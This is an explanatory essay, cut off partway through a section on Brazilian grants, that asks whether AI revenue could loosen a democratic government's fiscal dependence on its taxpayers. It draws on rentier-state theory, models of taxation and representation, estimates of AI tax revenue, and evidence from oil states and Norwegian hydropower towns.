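# How AI revenue could free a democratic government from dependence on its taxpayers

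## What does it mean for a government not to depend on its citizens for money?

Governments in rich democracies raise most of their money by taxing what their citizens earn and spend. Many political scientists and economists hold that this gives citizens fiscal leverage, meaning influence over a government because it needs money that they produce, pay or can refuse to grant. If a large part of national income passed through a few AI companies or state-owned data centres, a government might fund itself from those sources and depend less on everyone else's taxes. Oil had a similar effect in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which is why much of the theory comes from people who studied oil states.

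### How rich democracies pay their bills now

In fiscal year 2026, the US federal government collected $5.40 trillion. Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, working from Treasury data, put individual income taxes at 52.7% of that sum. Social insurance taxes, chiefly the payroll taxes behind Social Security and Medicare, made up another 33.5%. So about 86% of revenue came from taxes that fall mainly on people's earnings. The corporate income tax brought in 7.1% and customs duties 3.2%. Other sources, including fuel excises, estate taxes and fines, made up the remaining 3.5%.

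The corporate share has been falling despite the AI boom. Companies paid $530 billion in fiscal 2024 and $452 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the US Treasury's *Receipts by Source*, and $381 billion in fiscal 2026.

The US federal government gets little of its income from sources other than taxes. The closest category in the federal summary, miscellaneous receipts, came to $47.9 billion in fiscal 2025, under 1% of total receipts. That understates the real amount, since federal accountants record many fees and royalties, including those on offshore oil, as reductions in spending. Even so, the United States does not rely mainly on income from its property.

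Other rich countries rely on a different mix of taxes. According to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), social security contributions supplied an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023 across the organisation's 38 members, most of them rich democracies. Personal income tax supplied 23.7%, corporate income tax 11.9% and property taxes 5.1%. Value-added tax, a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production, supplied 20.5%, and other consumption taxes 10.8%. The United States relies much less on consumption taxes, which made up 15.7% of its tax revenue in 2022, against 31.6% across the OECD, according to the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank.

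Governments depend on wages even more than these figures show. In all 29 countries that gave the OECD a breakdown of personal income tax by type of income, most of the revenue came from employees' earnings. That share fell in two thirds of those countries between 2011 and 2023, so the dependence on wages is easing slightly, from a very high level.

Borrowing lets a government spend more than it collects in taxes. The US government spent $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026 and ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026), so it borrowed about 27 cents of every dollar it spent. But lenders expect to be repaid out of future taxes, so borrowing mostly postpones the government's need for its taxpayers.

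### Rent, and who really pays a tax

Oil money differs from wage taxes because much of it is economic rent, which is income above the minimum that would persuade someone to earn it. Suppose a company would pump oil from a field at any price above $20 a barrel, which already includes a normal profit, and the market pays $70. The other $50 is rent. A government can take most of it and the company will still pump the oil. If a government took the same share of people's wages, many of them would stop working, hide their income or leave.

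Monopolies also earn rents, and some AI companies may come to earn them. But rent is harder to separate from ordinary returns in an AI company's profits than in an oil company's. Once a company has trained a model, it may sell access for far more than the cost of running it, and the difference looks like rent. But the company spent billions on chips and research hoping to earn that difference, and if governments took all of it, investors would not fund the next model. Economists follow Alfred Marshall in calling this income a quasi-rent, because it behaves like rent once the investment has been made but like an ordinary return on capital before then. The need to preserve that return limits how much a state could take from AI without reducing the investment that produces the revenue.

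A second idea, tax incidence, is about who ends up poorer because of a tax, which can differ from who sends the payment to the treasury. American employers send in the Social Security and Medicare payroll taxes. They deduct half from workers' pay and owe the other half themselves, but most economists think workers also bear nearly all of the employers' half, through lower wages. Economists agree less about who bears the corporate income tax. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on fiscal matters, assigns three quarters of it to owners of capital and one quarter to workers.

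In 2026, the Supreme Court struck down a large portion of President Trump's tariffs, and the government paid $145 billion in refunds during the fiscal year, Reuters reported. The refunds went to the importers, who had paid the tariffs to the government. Shoppers who had paid higher prices because of the tariffs had no claim on the Treasury, even where they had borne the cost. Anyone judging an AI tax also has to ask who bears it, because an AI company may be the legal payer but recover the money from its customers.

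### The rentier state

A rentier state funds itself largely from rents, classically paid by foreigners, rather than from taxes on its population. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on the Shah's Iran. He defined a rentier state as a country that regularly receives substantial external rent, meaning payments from foreign people, companies or governments. Oil revenue was the main case, but he also counted the fees ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal and the payments countries receive for letting pipelines cross their land.

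Mahdavy was mostly interested in economic development. The politics came to the fore in *The Rentier State*, a collection of essays by several scholars that Beblawi and Luciani (1987) edited. Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who much later served as prime minister, set four conditions there:

- Rent predominates in the economy.
- The rent comes from abroad, so the country can manage without a strong productive sector of its own.
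- Only a small part of the population takes part in generating the rent, while the majority distributes it or lives on it.
- The government is the main recipient.

AI would meet some of Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state sooner than others. The third, that only a few people generate the rent, would hold almost at once, because few people work at the companies that build the leading models. The fourth, that the government is the main recipient of the rent, does not hold today. AI income goes to shareholders, employees and suppliers, and a government would have to tax, own or charge for something to collect it.

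The classical definition of a rentier state requires that rent come from abroad, and only some AI revenue does. Levins (2017), restating the theory, explains that rent from inside a country is a transfer between its own residents. If an American company charges American customers a monopoly price for AI and the US government taxes the profit, Americans are still funding their government indirectly, so this revenue would not make the US a rentier state under the classical definition. Revenue from subscribers in Germany or Brazil would meet the requirement because it comes from abroad.

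That rule is sound for classifying economies, but it is probably too strict as a guide to political leverage. Even when domestic customers supply all the money, they are in a poor position to bargain over it if they can't do without the service and don't know that part of its price goes to the state.

Giacomo Luciani, Beblawi's co-editor, distinguished production states, which tax the domestic economy and so have to look after it, from allocation states, which receive their income from abroad and spend it. He set the threshold for an allocation state at about 40% of revenue from oil or other foreign sources, and added that the state's spending had to be a substantial share of the economy. The 40% figure is a convention, and states need not change abruptly when they cross it, but it is a useful indication of scale. For comparison, the entire US corporate income tax supplies 7% of federal receipts.

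### Where fiscal leverage comes from

The claim that taxation gives citizens influence bundles together several mechanisms, and AI revenue would not affect them all equally.

"A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government" (1985), by Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien, gives the best-known account of why a ruler who needs tax revenue would give taxpayers influence. It models a ruler who taxes people whose wealth differs in how easily they can hide or move it. Landowners can't move their land, but a merchant who dislikes a tax can ship goods and money elsewhere. A ruler who taxes movable wealth too heavily ends up with less of it to tax, and does better by offering its owners something in return, such as a say over policy. In the model, the more a group's taxable wealth shrinks in response to taxation, the more weight the ruler gives to that group's wishes.

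This mechanism helps ordinary citizens less than people who cite it tend to assume. A nurse with a mortgage cannot easily move abroad, and the hospital withholds the nurse's income tax before payday. A few AI companies that could move their computing to another country would be much more like the merchants in the model.

Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) starts from the cost of collecting taxes. Forcing people to pay requires assessors, auditors and courts, so it costs less if most people pay without being forced. Levi called this quasi-voluntary compliance. People who don't pay can be punished, but people mainly pay because they think the government keeps its side of the bargain and their neighbours are paying too. Rulers therefore have a reason to bargain with taxpayers and keep their promises.

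Here too, modern administration has weakened citizens' bargaining power, because it leaves most wage earners little choice about cooperating with tax collection. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, estimates that Americans misreport only about 1% of the income that employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of the income that nobody else reports to the agency.

Mancur Olson's "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993) argues that a ruler can have a reason to want people to prosper even if they never bargain with him. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a "stationary bandit" taxes the same people every year and so gains when they prosper. Later work by Olson and Martin McGuire expressed this mathematically. If a ruler collects a share *t* of each extra dollar of national income, then spending one more dollar on roads or schools pays for itself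 only if it raises national income by at least 1/*t* dollars. The average OECD country collected 34.1% of GDP in tax in 2024, and at that rate each extra dollar of spending has to raise national income by about $3. If a self-interested government drew only 5% of national income from its people's activity and got the rest of its money elsewhere, each extra dollar would have to raise national income by $20.

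Olson's ruler cares only about revenue, but elected governments have other reasons to build schools. The arithmetic measures how much of the motive to build them would remain if those other reasons failed.

The last mechanism is the legislature's formal, legal power over public money. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 58 (1788) that this power was the most effective weapon a constitution could give the people's representatives. Legislatures consent to taxes and pass appropriations, the laws that permit public money to be spent for a stated purpose, and they can attach conditions to either. Parliaments fought kings over these powers for centuries. A government that earns income from property can raise money without the legislature's consent to a tax, but it still needs an appropriation to spend it.

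Citizens have three roles in these arguments. As taxpayers, they can resist, bargain or leave, and this is the role Bates, Lien and Levi had in mind. As workers and consumers, they produce the income and spending that are taxed, which the government Olson describes has to care about even if they never protest. As voters, they choose the legislature that grants the money. A democracy could stop needing its citizens as taxpayers and workers while still counting their votes as before.

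It is debatable how bad this independence would be. Politicians court retired people even though they pay little payroll tax, which suggests that votes can give people influence. But elections happen only every few years, and the government may be able to bend the rules. It has more to lose by doing so if its income depends on millions of people going to work. Studies of actual governments offer relevant evidence, though none has yet examined a government with AI revenue.

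### A measure and five tests

The dependence share is the part of government spending that is paid for by taxes whose burden falls on ordinary citizens:

**dependence share = taxes borne by ordinary citizens ÷ total government spending**

Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year. Ordinary citizens bear $65 billion of that through taxes on their wages and purchases, and business taxes, fees and borrowing cover the other $35 billion, so the dependence share is 65%. The government then receives $30 billion in AI revenue, all from foreign customers. If it uses the money to cut taxes on wages, citizens bear $35 billion out of $100 billion, and the share falls to 35%. If it spends the money and leaves taxes unchanged, citizens still bear $65 billion, but total spending rises to $130 billion, so the share falls to 50%.

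Much of this drop in dependence can disappear if companies pass their taxes on to citizens. Suppose the $30 billion comes from a tax on domestic AI companies, which pass $20 billion of it on to ordinary households through higher prices. With the wage tax cut in place, citizens now bear $55 billion of the $100 billion, so the dependence share is 55%. Looking only at who sends in the payments would still put it at 35%.

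US federal income and payroll taxes paid for 63% of federal spending in fiscal 2026. If we assume that ordinary people also bear tariffs and a quarter of the corporate tax, the share of spending that depends on them rises to about 67%. This dependence share falls to about half if we leave out the income tax paid by the top 1% of earners, which has been roughly 40% of all federal income tax in recent years. Heavy borrowing also lowers the share, but it doesn't make the government independent of anyone for long. The share is best for comparing funding arrangements under the same assumptions.

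A single ratio also cannot show whether citizens could do anything with the leverage they have. Later sections therefore put five tests to every route by which AI money might reach a state:

1. **Who bears the cost?** People who end up poorer because of a charge have a reason to care how the government spends it, and foreigners who bear it have no vote.
2. **Who can withhold the money?** Influence goes to whoever can stop the flow, whether that is millions of workers or the board of one company.
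3. **Does it grow with citizens' prosperity?** If it does, even a selfish government has a motive to keep people healthy, educated and employed.
4. **Do citizens notice it?** People rarely demand an account of money that they do not know they have paid.
5. **Must the legislature vote on it?** Money that arrives without a vote gives elected representatives nothing to refuse.

Existing taxes do not fully pass all five tests either. Consumers bear most of a value-added tax, and it grows when they prosper. But they can withhold it only by buying less, and they may hardly notice it in European shops, where shelf prices include it. British income tax does well on the last test because it lapses unless Parliament renews it every year, whereas value-added tax in Britain continues until Parliament changes the law. An oil royalty fails all five tests when it comes from foreign buyers under a decades-old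 contract and goes into an account that the legislature does not control.

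## Why might AI reduce that dependence, and how large would AI revenue have to be?

The argument that AI could free a government from its taxpayers has four premises:

1. AI systems take over much of the work that people now do for pay.
2. The money that employers used to spend on wages goes to the owners of AI models, chips and data centres.
3. Governments manage to collect a large part of that money.
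4. A government that lives on it needs its people less, and so pays less attention to what they want.

Economists who write about AI mostly debate its effects on work and wages. They say less about whether governments could collect enough revenue from AI, and current US tax receipts give some reason to doubt it. Most of the evidence for the claim that governments with that revenue would neglect their people comes from oil states and the history of taxation.

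### Two versions of the argument

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, starts from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine attribute this to incentives. A government that taxes engineers and shopkeepers earns more when it has more of them, so it builds schools and roads, but a government that sells oil gets no extra revenue from a better school. They expect AI that can replace workers to put all governments, and large companies too, in the oil seller's position.

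They expect governments to keep collecting taxes, but from corporations. They note that oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, far more than corporate taxes supply in the average OECD country. They suggest watching for when other countries' revenue starts to resemble that of the oil states. But they also say Norway escaped the resource curse because it had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. So the revenue share can show that a government has become less dependent on its people, but not that it has started to neglect them.

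Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, and because an oil state still needs people to run it. *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, a chapter of the same series, lists three reasons states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: Enlightenment ideas, growing wealth, and the state's own interest in having free and educated citizens. AI would add to the wealth but remove that interest. Drago and Laine concede that incentives influence institutions but don't determine what they do.

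*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because institutions can't run without human work. The paper applies this to taxation. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has to look after their skills and productivity. If AI produced much of a country's output, the state would come to rely on AI profits, and it would lose less by taking away people's rights.

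The two accounts differ over who does the damage. Drago and Laine describe powerful people and organisations that follow their interests and stop investing in everyone else. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody has to want the result. Companies adopt AI because their competitors have, ministries automate to save money, and eventually even politicians lose much of their control.

They also worry about redistribution for different reasons. Drago and Laine doubt that governments would share AI's gains, because a country that spent its AI taxes on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger even if governments do share, because people who live on state payments lose their economic hold over the state while the state gains one over them. They still list progressive taxation of AI revenue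 as a possible remedy, and don't resolve the problem that a tax that protects people from the owners of AI can leave them more exposed to their government. The worry Kulveit and colleagues raise is more useful for thinking about fiscal leverage, because it applies to generous governments as well as selfish ones.

### What happens to a tax on wages

Income and payroll taxes withheld by employers and other payers made up about two thirds of US government revenue in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). The government could lose much of this revenue if AI took over a large share of jobs.

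Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how much a labour tax could still raise. In their model, owners of capital receive a share α of national income and workers receive the rest, 1 − α. A second number, ε, measures how strongly people cut back their work when a tax leaves them with less of their pay. Raising the tax rate takes more from each dollar of wages but also reduces the wages there are to tax, so revenue peaks at some rate. At the peak, revenue as a share of output is:

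**maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))**

The tax rate that produces this maximum is 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)). The table shows the results of both formulas with ε = 0.5, a moderate value chosen for illustration.

| Capital's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (close to the US today) | 77% | 46% |
| 70% | 87% | 26% |
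| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

US federal, state and local taxes together come to about 25% of output. If capital received 70% of income, a tax on wages could barely raise that much, and only at a rate no democracy has tried on ordinary workers. As capital's share approaches 100%, the most a wage tax can raise approaches zero.

The formula gives a share of output, not a dollar amount. Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI powerful enough to shrink labour's share would probably also make the economy much larger, so wages and the taxes on them could rise in dollars. But fiscal leverage depends on the share. If wage taxes doubled while AI revenue grew twentyfold, the government would have less to fear from unhappy workers, even though they were paying it more.

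Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In Stage 1, people do little paid work but still consume most of what the economy produces. The government then relies mainly on consumption taxes, which also reach the owners of capital when they spend. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems use more and more of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. A government would then have to tax the AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

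In Stage 1, citizens would still pay the taxes, but many of those without wages would pay them with money they got from the government. Someone who receives $2,000 a month from the state and pays $400 of it back in sales tax isn't funding the state, so counting that $400 as a tax borne by citizens would overstate the dependence share. The real contributors would be people living on dividends, rents and other income from capital, so citizens' leverage in Stage 1 would depend heavily on how many of them owned capital.

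### Would labour's share really fall that far?

Nobody knows how much work AI will replace. Forecasts of AI's effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute.

In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, rejects the fear that AI will shrink labour's share of income. That share stayed mostly between 57% and 64% in the US from the 1950s to 2023, through the arrival of computers and the internet. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new jobs, as earlier generations did. It also calculates that labour's share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year for tax revenue to drop below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. To keep revenue below that level as the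 economy grew, the share would have to keep falling, to about 47% in the second year and 21% in the tenth.

The historical record is good evidence about ordinary technologies. ITIF's calculation is less reassuring than it looks. Its starting figures imply annual growth of more than 4%, which matches US growth before adjusting for inflation. If the government collected the same $4.7 trillion ten years later, that would be about 11% of GDP, down from 17%, and each dollar would buy less. But ITIF also overestimates the revenue loss, because it assumes that income lost by workers yields no extra tax when it becomes profit.

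ITIF's numbers imply that citizens can lose fiscal leverage without the treasury losing any money, though ITIF doesn't discuss this. Its assumptions put taxes on labour at about 57% of revenue at the start. If labour's share fell to 21% by the tenth year, total revenue would be the same as before, but labour taxes would supply only about a third of it.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* offers a stronger objection. Computers perform a huge number of tasks, but so cheaply that households spend far more on housing or restaurant meals than on computing. Farm machinery replaced most farm jobs while labour as a whole did well. If AI becomes equally cheap, it could do most of the work in the economy and still account for a small share of income. The comparison is weaker for AI that can do nearly every job, because people who left farms found work in factories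 and offices that tractors couldn't do.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) accepts that capital's share might rise a great deal but thinks public finance would need less of an overhaul than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Weinzierl argues that total wages may hold up if output booms. Most rich countries already tax consumption, and taxes on dividends, capital gains and company profits are common even though many theorists advise against taxing the normal return on capital. Weinzierl thinks these taxes also help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that could outweigh the loss of investment they cause. Weinzierl doubts that taxation would mean much in Stage 2 if people no longer controlled the AI, since it is unclear why the AI would let them tax it.

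A government that already knows how to tax capital would find it easier to replace wage taxes with AI revenue. That is reassuring for a finance minister, but less so for anyone worried about taxpayers losing leverage over their government.

### A poorer government or a freer one

AI would make a government less dependent on its citizens only if AI revenue more than replaced the wage taxes it lost. If wage taxes shrank and AI revenue didn't make up the difference, the government would be poorer and would depend more on its remaining taxpayers. Discussions of AI and taxes often confuse these two outcomes.

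Most models of AI's fiscal effects under current US law predict something closer to the poorer government. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates an economy in which AI replaces all human labour and one in which it displaces 10% of the workforce. The simulations vary whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. Federal revenue proved highly vulnerable because so much of it comes from taxes on earnings. Even when displaced workers found jobs with similar pay, the fiscal shock was equivalent to that of a recession.

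When monopolists own the AI, most of the replaced workers' pay turns into profit, which the government taxes less than wages. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. At 2026 rates, an unmarried software engineer earning $300,000 and their employer together owe about $100,000 in federal income and payroll taxes. If an AI system that cost nothing replaced the engineer, the company's profit would rise by about $316,000, including the payroll tax it no longer owed. Corporate tax at 21% would take $66,000 of that, so the Treasury would lose a third of what it used to collect, at least until shareholders paid tax on dividends or capital gains. Companies often pay less than 21% because of deductions.

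When companies sell AI at cost, they make little profit for the government to tax. Customers gain from lower prices, but the government loses both wage taxes and corporate taxes. Competition among AI companies therefore makes it harder for a state to fund itself from AI revenue.

To reduce the damage, Price and Suresh recommend shifting from labour taxes towards corporate and excise taxes. If AI produces large windfalls for a few firms, they suggest considering regulation, special taxes or nationalisation. These measures are sensible for a government facing a shortfall, but they would also make it less dependent on workers, which could weaken citizens' leverage.

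Milder scenarios would also bring in little revenue. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, assuming the economy grows by 3.3% a year while labour's share of income falls. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) points out that the forecast deficit for 2030 is about ten times as large.

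AI can also improve a government's finances without making it less dependent on its taxpayers. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes a scenario in which AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 39% of GDP. Most of the reduction comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and higher revenue relative to GDP contributes only 2 points. Taxes on wages still fund the government, so citizens have roughly the same leverage as before.

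Congress would have to choose to collect AI revenue, but it has recently cut business taxes. American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit Lack of Progress Report July 2026* (2026) attributes the recent fall in corporate income tax receipts to business tax changes, including larger deductions, in the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's 2025 tax law. The changes came during a boom in data centre spending, some of which companies can now deduct immediately.

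### What 40% of federal revenue would take

By Luciani's threshold, a state lives on outside income when that income makes up about 40% of its revenue. US federal revenue was $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, so AI would have to bring in $2.16 trillion if it replaced existing taxes and total revenue stayed the same. If the government kept its existing taxes and added AI revenue on top, the total would grow, and AI would have to bring in $3.60 trillion.

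| | AI revenue needed each year | AI profit needed, taxed at 21% | AI profit needed, taxed at 42% | Public fund needed, paying 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI money replaces other taxes | $2.16 trillion | $10.3 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $43 trillion |
| AI money comes on top | $3.60 trillion | $17.1 trillion | $8.6 trillion | $72 trillion |

The smallest profit figure at the current tax rate, $10.3 trillion, is about a third of US GDP and roughly two and a half times the annual profits of all US corporations, which are about $4 trillion. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, earned about $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. That profit would have to double more than six times to reach $10.3 trillion. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together earned roughly $500 billion in their last full financial years before February 2026, much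 of it from advertising, shopping and ordinary software.

Companies that sell access to AI models are further from the target. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had combined sales of $100 billion a year and no costs, a 21% tax would raise $21 billion, or 1% of the target.

The corporate tax collects less than even these figures imply. In fiscal 2026 it raised $381 billion. That was less than a tenth of corporate profits, because of deductions and because many businesses pay through their owners' personal tax returns. At that rate, reaching the threshold would require more than $20 trillion of AI profit.

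A public fund would also need to be huge. At the end of 2025 the US stock market was worth roughly $70 trillion, so a $43 trillion fund would have had to own well over half of it. Norway's oil fund, the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, holds about $2 trillion.

An optimistic estimate in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) is that AI would add $1 trillion a year to net federal revenue by 2036, less than half the target. Much of that added revenue would come from taxes on higher wages, so the government would still depend on workers as much as before.

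The target would be easier to reach if AI became much more productive and governments took a larger share of the income from it. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates that to fund a transfer worth 11% of GDP, AI would have to be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks that machines can do. This assumes the government captures about 15% of the income from AI capital. If it captured a third, 3.2 times would be enough. The 40% threshold is about 7% of US GDP. Scaling Nayebi's results down to that size gives about 4.2 times at the lower capture rate and 2.4 times at the higher one.

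Nayebi designed the model as a stress test, not a forecast. It counts all income from AI capital as available to the state, including the return that investors need. Still, it suggests that tax policy could matter as much as technical progress. It also supports the point about competition, since more competitive AI markets leave the state less profit to draw on.

If the US received $2 trillion a year from AI, it might reduce its dependence on lenders before its dependence on taxpayers. That sum would roughly cover the fiscal 2026 deficit. Servicing the federal debt alone cost $1.36 trillion that year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). If the government kept its existing taxes and used the AI money to stop borrowing, it would need lenders less, but citizens would still pay for the same share of its spending. That share would fall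 only if the government cut citizens' taxes or spent more, and voters might well welcome either.

Smaller countries could reach the threshold much sooner. A country with $100 billion of government revenue would need $40 billion from AI, which is what a 21% tax raises on about $190 billion of profit. That profit is more than Nvidia earned in its last full financial year, but less than Nvidia and Alphabet earned together. The difficulty would be making that much profit taxable in a small country.

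## Do governments answer less to citizens when they tax them less?

AI revenue on that scale would weaken citizens' leverage only if governments respond less to people whose taxes they do not need. Researchers have tested this using revenue from oil, hydropower and central government grants, all of which can fund a government without local people paying much.

Windfalls are hard to interpret because they give a government more money and also reduce the share that taxpayers supply. If a town strikes oil and its mayor builds a swimming pool that nobody uses, the reason could be that the town is rich or that its residents aren't paying. Only the second explanation involves fiscal leverage, and several of the best-known studies can't separate the two.

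### Oil and democracy across countries

The political scientist Michael Ross is the best-known defender of the view that oil holds back democracy. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable and increases some types of corruption.

Early tests compared many countries at once. In one data set covering 113 states between 1971 and 1997, states that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies were less democratic five years later, even after the model controlled for income, religion and how democratic they had been to begin with. But oil states differ from other states in ways that no list of controls fully covers. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. In a version of the test that compared each country only with its own past, the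 effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Ross's *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) found that taxes pushed countries towards democracy when they were high relative to the services people got in return, but that heavy taxes alone did not. If that is right, a government that used AI revenue to tax lightly and spend generously would face less pressure from its citizens than almost any other.

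In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) tracked individual countries over long periods instead of comparing different countries. A country's own past is usually a better comparison than another country, because its geography and colonial history stay the same. They found no tendency for a country to become less democratic as it came to depend more on oil or minerals. Their 2011 version went back to 1800.

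Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and agreed that there was no strong sign of an oil curse between 1800 and the 1970s. But the long period covered was a weakness, because no country produced any oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person. Foreign companies also kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced better terms. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the other countries' rate was five times as high.

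They also objected to how Haber and Menaldo had read the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Haber and Menaldo classed 45 as helped or unharmed because most had grown more democratic over time, but countries without oil had done so faster.

The timing fits the idea that rent changes politics much more when the government collects it than when companies keep it. It is not conclusive, because democracy spread through Latin America and eastern Europe in the same period, the 1980s and early 1990s, for reasons that had little to do with oil, while the Gulf monarchies stayed as they were.

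Evidence from countries that are running out of oil is somewhat stronger, because geology strongly influences when production peaks. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries past their peak. Ten years later, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

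Most of this research is about whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether existing democracies become less responsive to their citizens. One study of both, *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, found that non-tax revenue, including oil income and foreign aid, made democracies and dictatorships more stable. In democracies, this revenue was associated with lower taxes on the rich. The cross-country evidence therefore gives little reason to expect AI revenue to topple an elected government, but it leaves open whether that government would serve its people worse.

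### Norway's hydropower towns

The best evidence comes from local governments within a single country, because they share the same constitution, courts and national press. Norway is especially useful because it is rich and has long been a democracy.

Norwegian municipalities run schools, day care, nursing homes and local health services. Some also have steep rivers, and the companies that generate hydropower there have to pay the municipality. Most of the money is property tax on the power plants. The rest comes from a tax on each kilowatt-hour and from a right to buy some of the electricity below the market price. This is about as close as existing evidence gets to a local tax on data centres, since a few companies with a lot of expensive equipment make the payments and most residents pay none of this money.

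Hydropower supplied 5% of the average municipality's revenue in 2007, but between 45% and 67% in the eight municipalities with the highest revenue per person, all above Luciani's 40% threshold. Bykle, with 902 inhabitants, had the equivalent of about $18,000 per person to spend, more than three times the average.

Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, measured how efficiently municipalities used their money from 2001 to 2007, with between 357 and 387 municipalities in each year's data. They divided an index of the quantity and quality of six services by each municipality's spending on them. Simply comparing rich and poor municipalities would have been misleading, because a badly run council may raise more revenue to make up for its own waste. So they predicted each municipality's hydropower income from things a council can't control, such as the steepness and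 flow of its rivers, rainfall and the national price of electricity, and used only the differences in revenue that this prediction explained.

An extra 1,000 kroner per person, about $165, lowered efficiency by 2.6 points on a scale where the average is a little over 100. That is a big effect, given that the extra money was about 4% of average revenue. If spending on the six services had risen in proportion, the services would have improved by less than 2%, so more than half of the increase would have bought no measurable improvement.

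Borge and colleagues then split revenue into hydropower money and everything else, to see whether the source mattered as well as the amount. The table shows the change in efficiency, in points, for each extra 1,000 kroner per person.

| | Hydropower money | Other revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing municipalities with one another | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| Following each municipality over time | −3.0 | −3.9 |

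Hydropower money looks far more harmful than other revenue in the first row and slightly less harmful in the second, and both differences are statistically significant. The second row is more trustworthy because places with a lot of rent tend to be unusual in other ways too, as Haber and Menaldo argued about countries. Borge and colleagues concluded that more money made councils less efficient but that untaxed money was no worse than the rest. They also questioned the rentier theory's logic, asking why a wasted dollar of resource revenue should be worse than a wasted dollar of tax.

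This study is the best evidence against the worry about AI revenue, but it compares hydropower money with other money that also arrives without much local consent. The "other revenue" in the table is mostly central government grants, plus income and wealth taxes whose rates the central government largely controls. A council doesn't have to persuade its residents to pay any of that. The study may therefore be weak evidence about a tax that politicians have to defend to the people who pay it. Borge and colleagues also had no equivalent of the river data for the other revenue, and they call that part of their work preliminary.

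The people of Bykle also pay Norwegian income tax and value-added tax, however much revenue the municipality gets from its rivers. The state as a whole still depended on the residents of every municipality in the study.

### Taxes against windfalls in Brazil and Colombia

Brazilian municipalities receive federal grants that jump when their population passes certain thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets more than a nearly identical town just below it. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) uses these jumps to study how extra money affects local politics. The sample covered 1,202 municipalities, according to IDP's *Constitutional Transfers from the Municipal Participation Fund*, a Brazilian summary of the research. Larger grants increased the corruption that federal auditors recorded and led to less educated candidates for mayor. Todesco's *More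 Transfers, More Corruption* reports that sitting mayors also became more likely to win re-election, even though they were stealing more.

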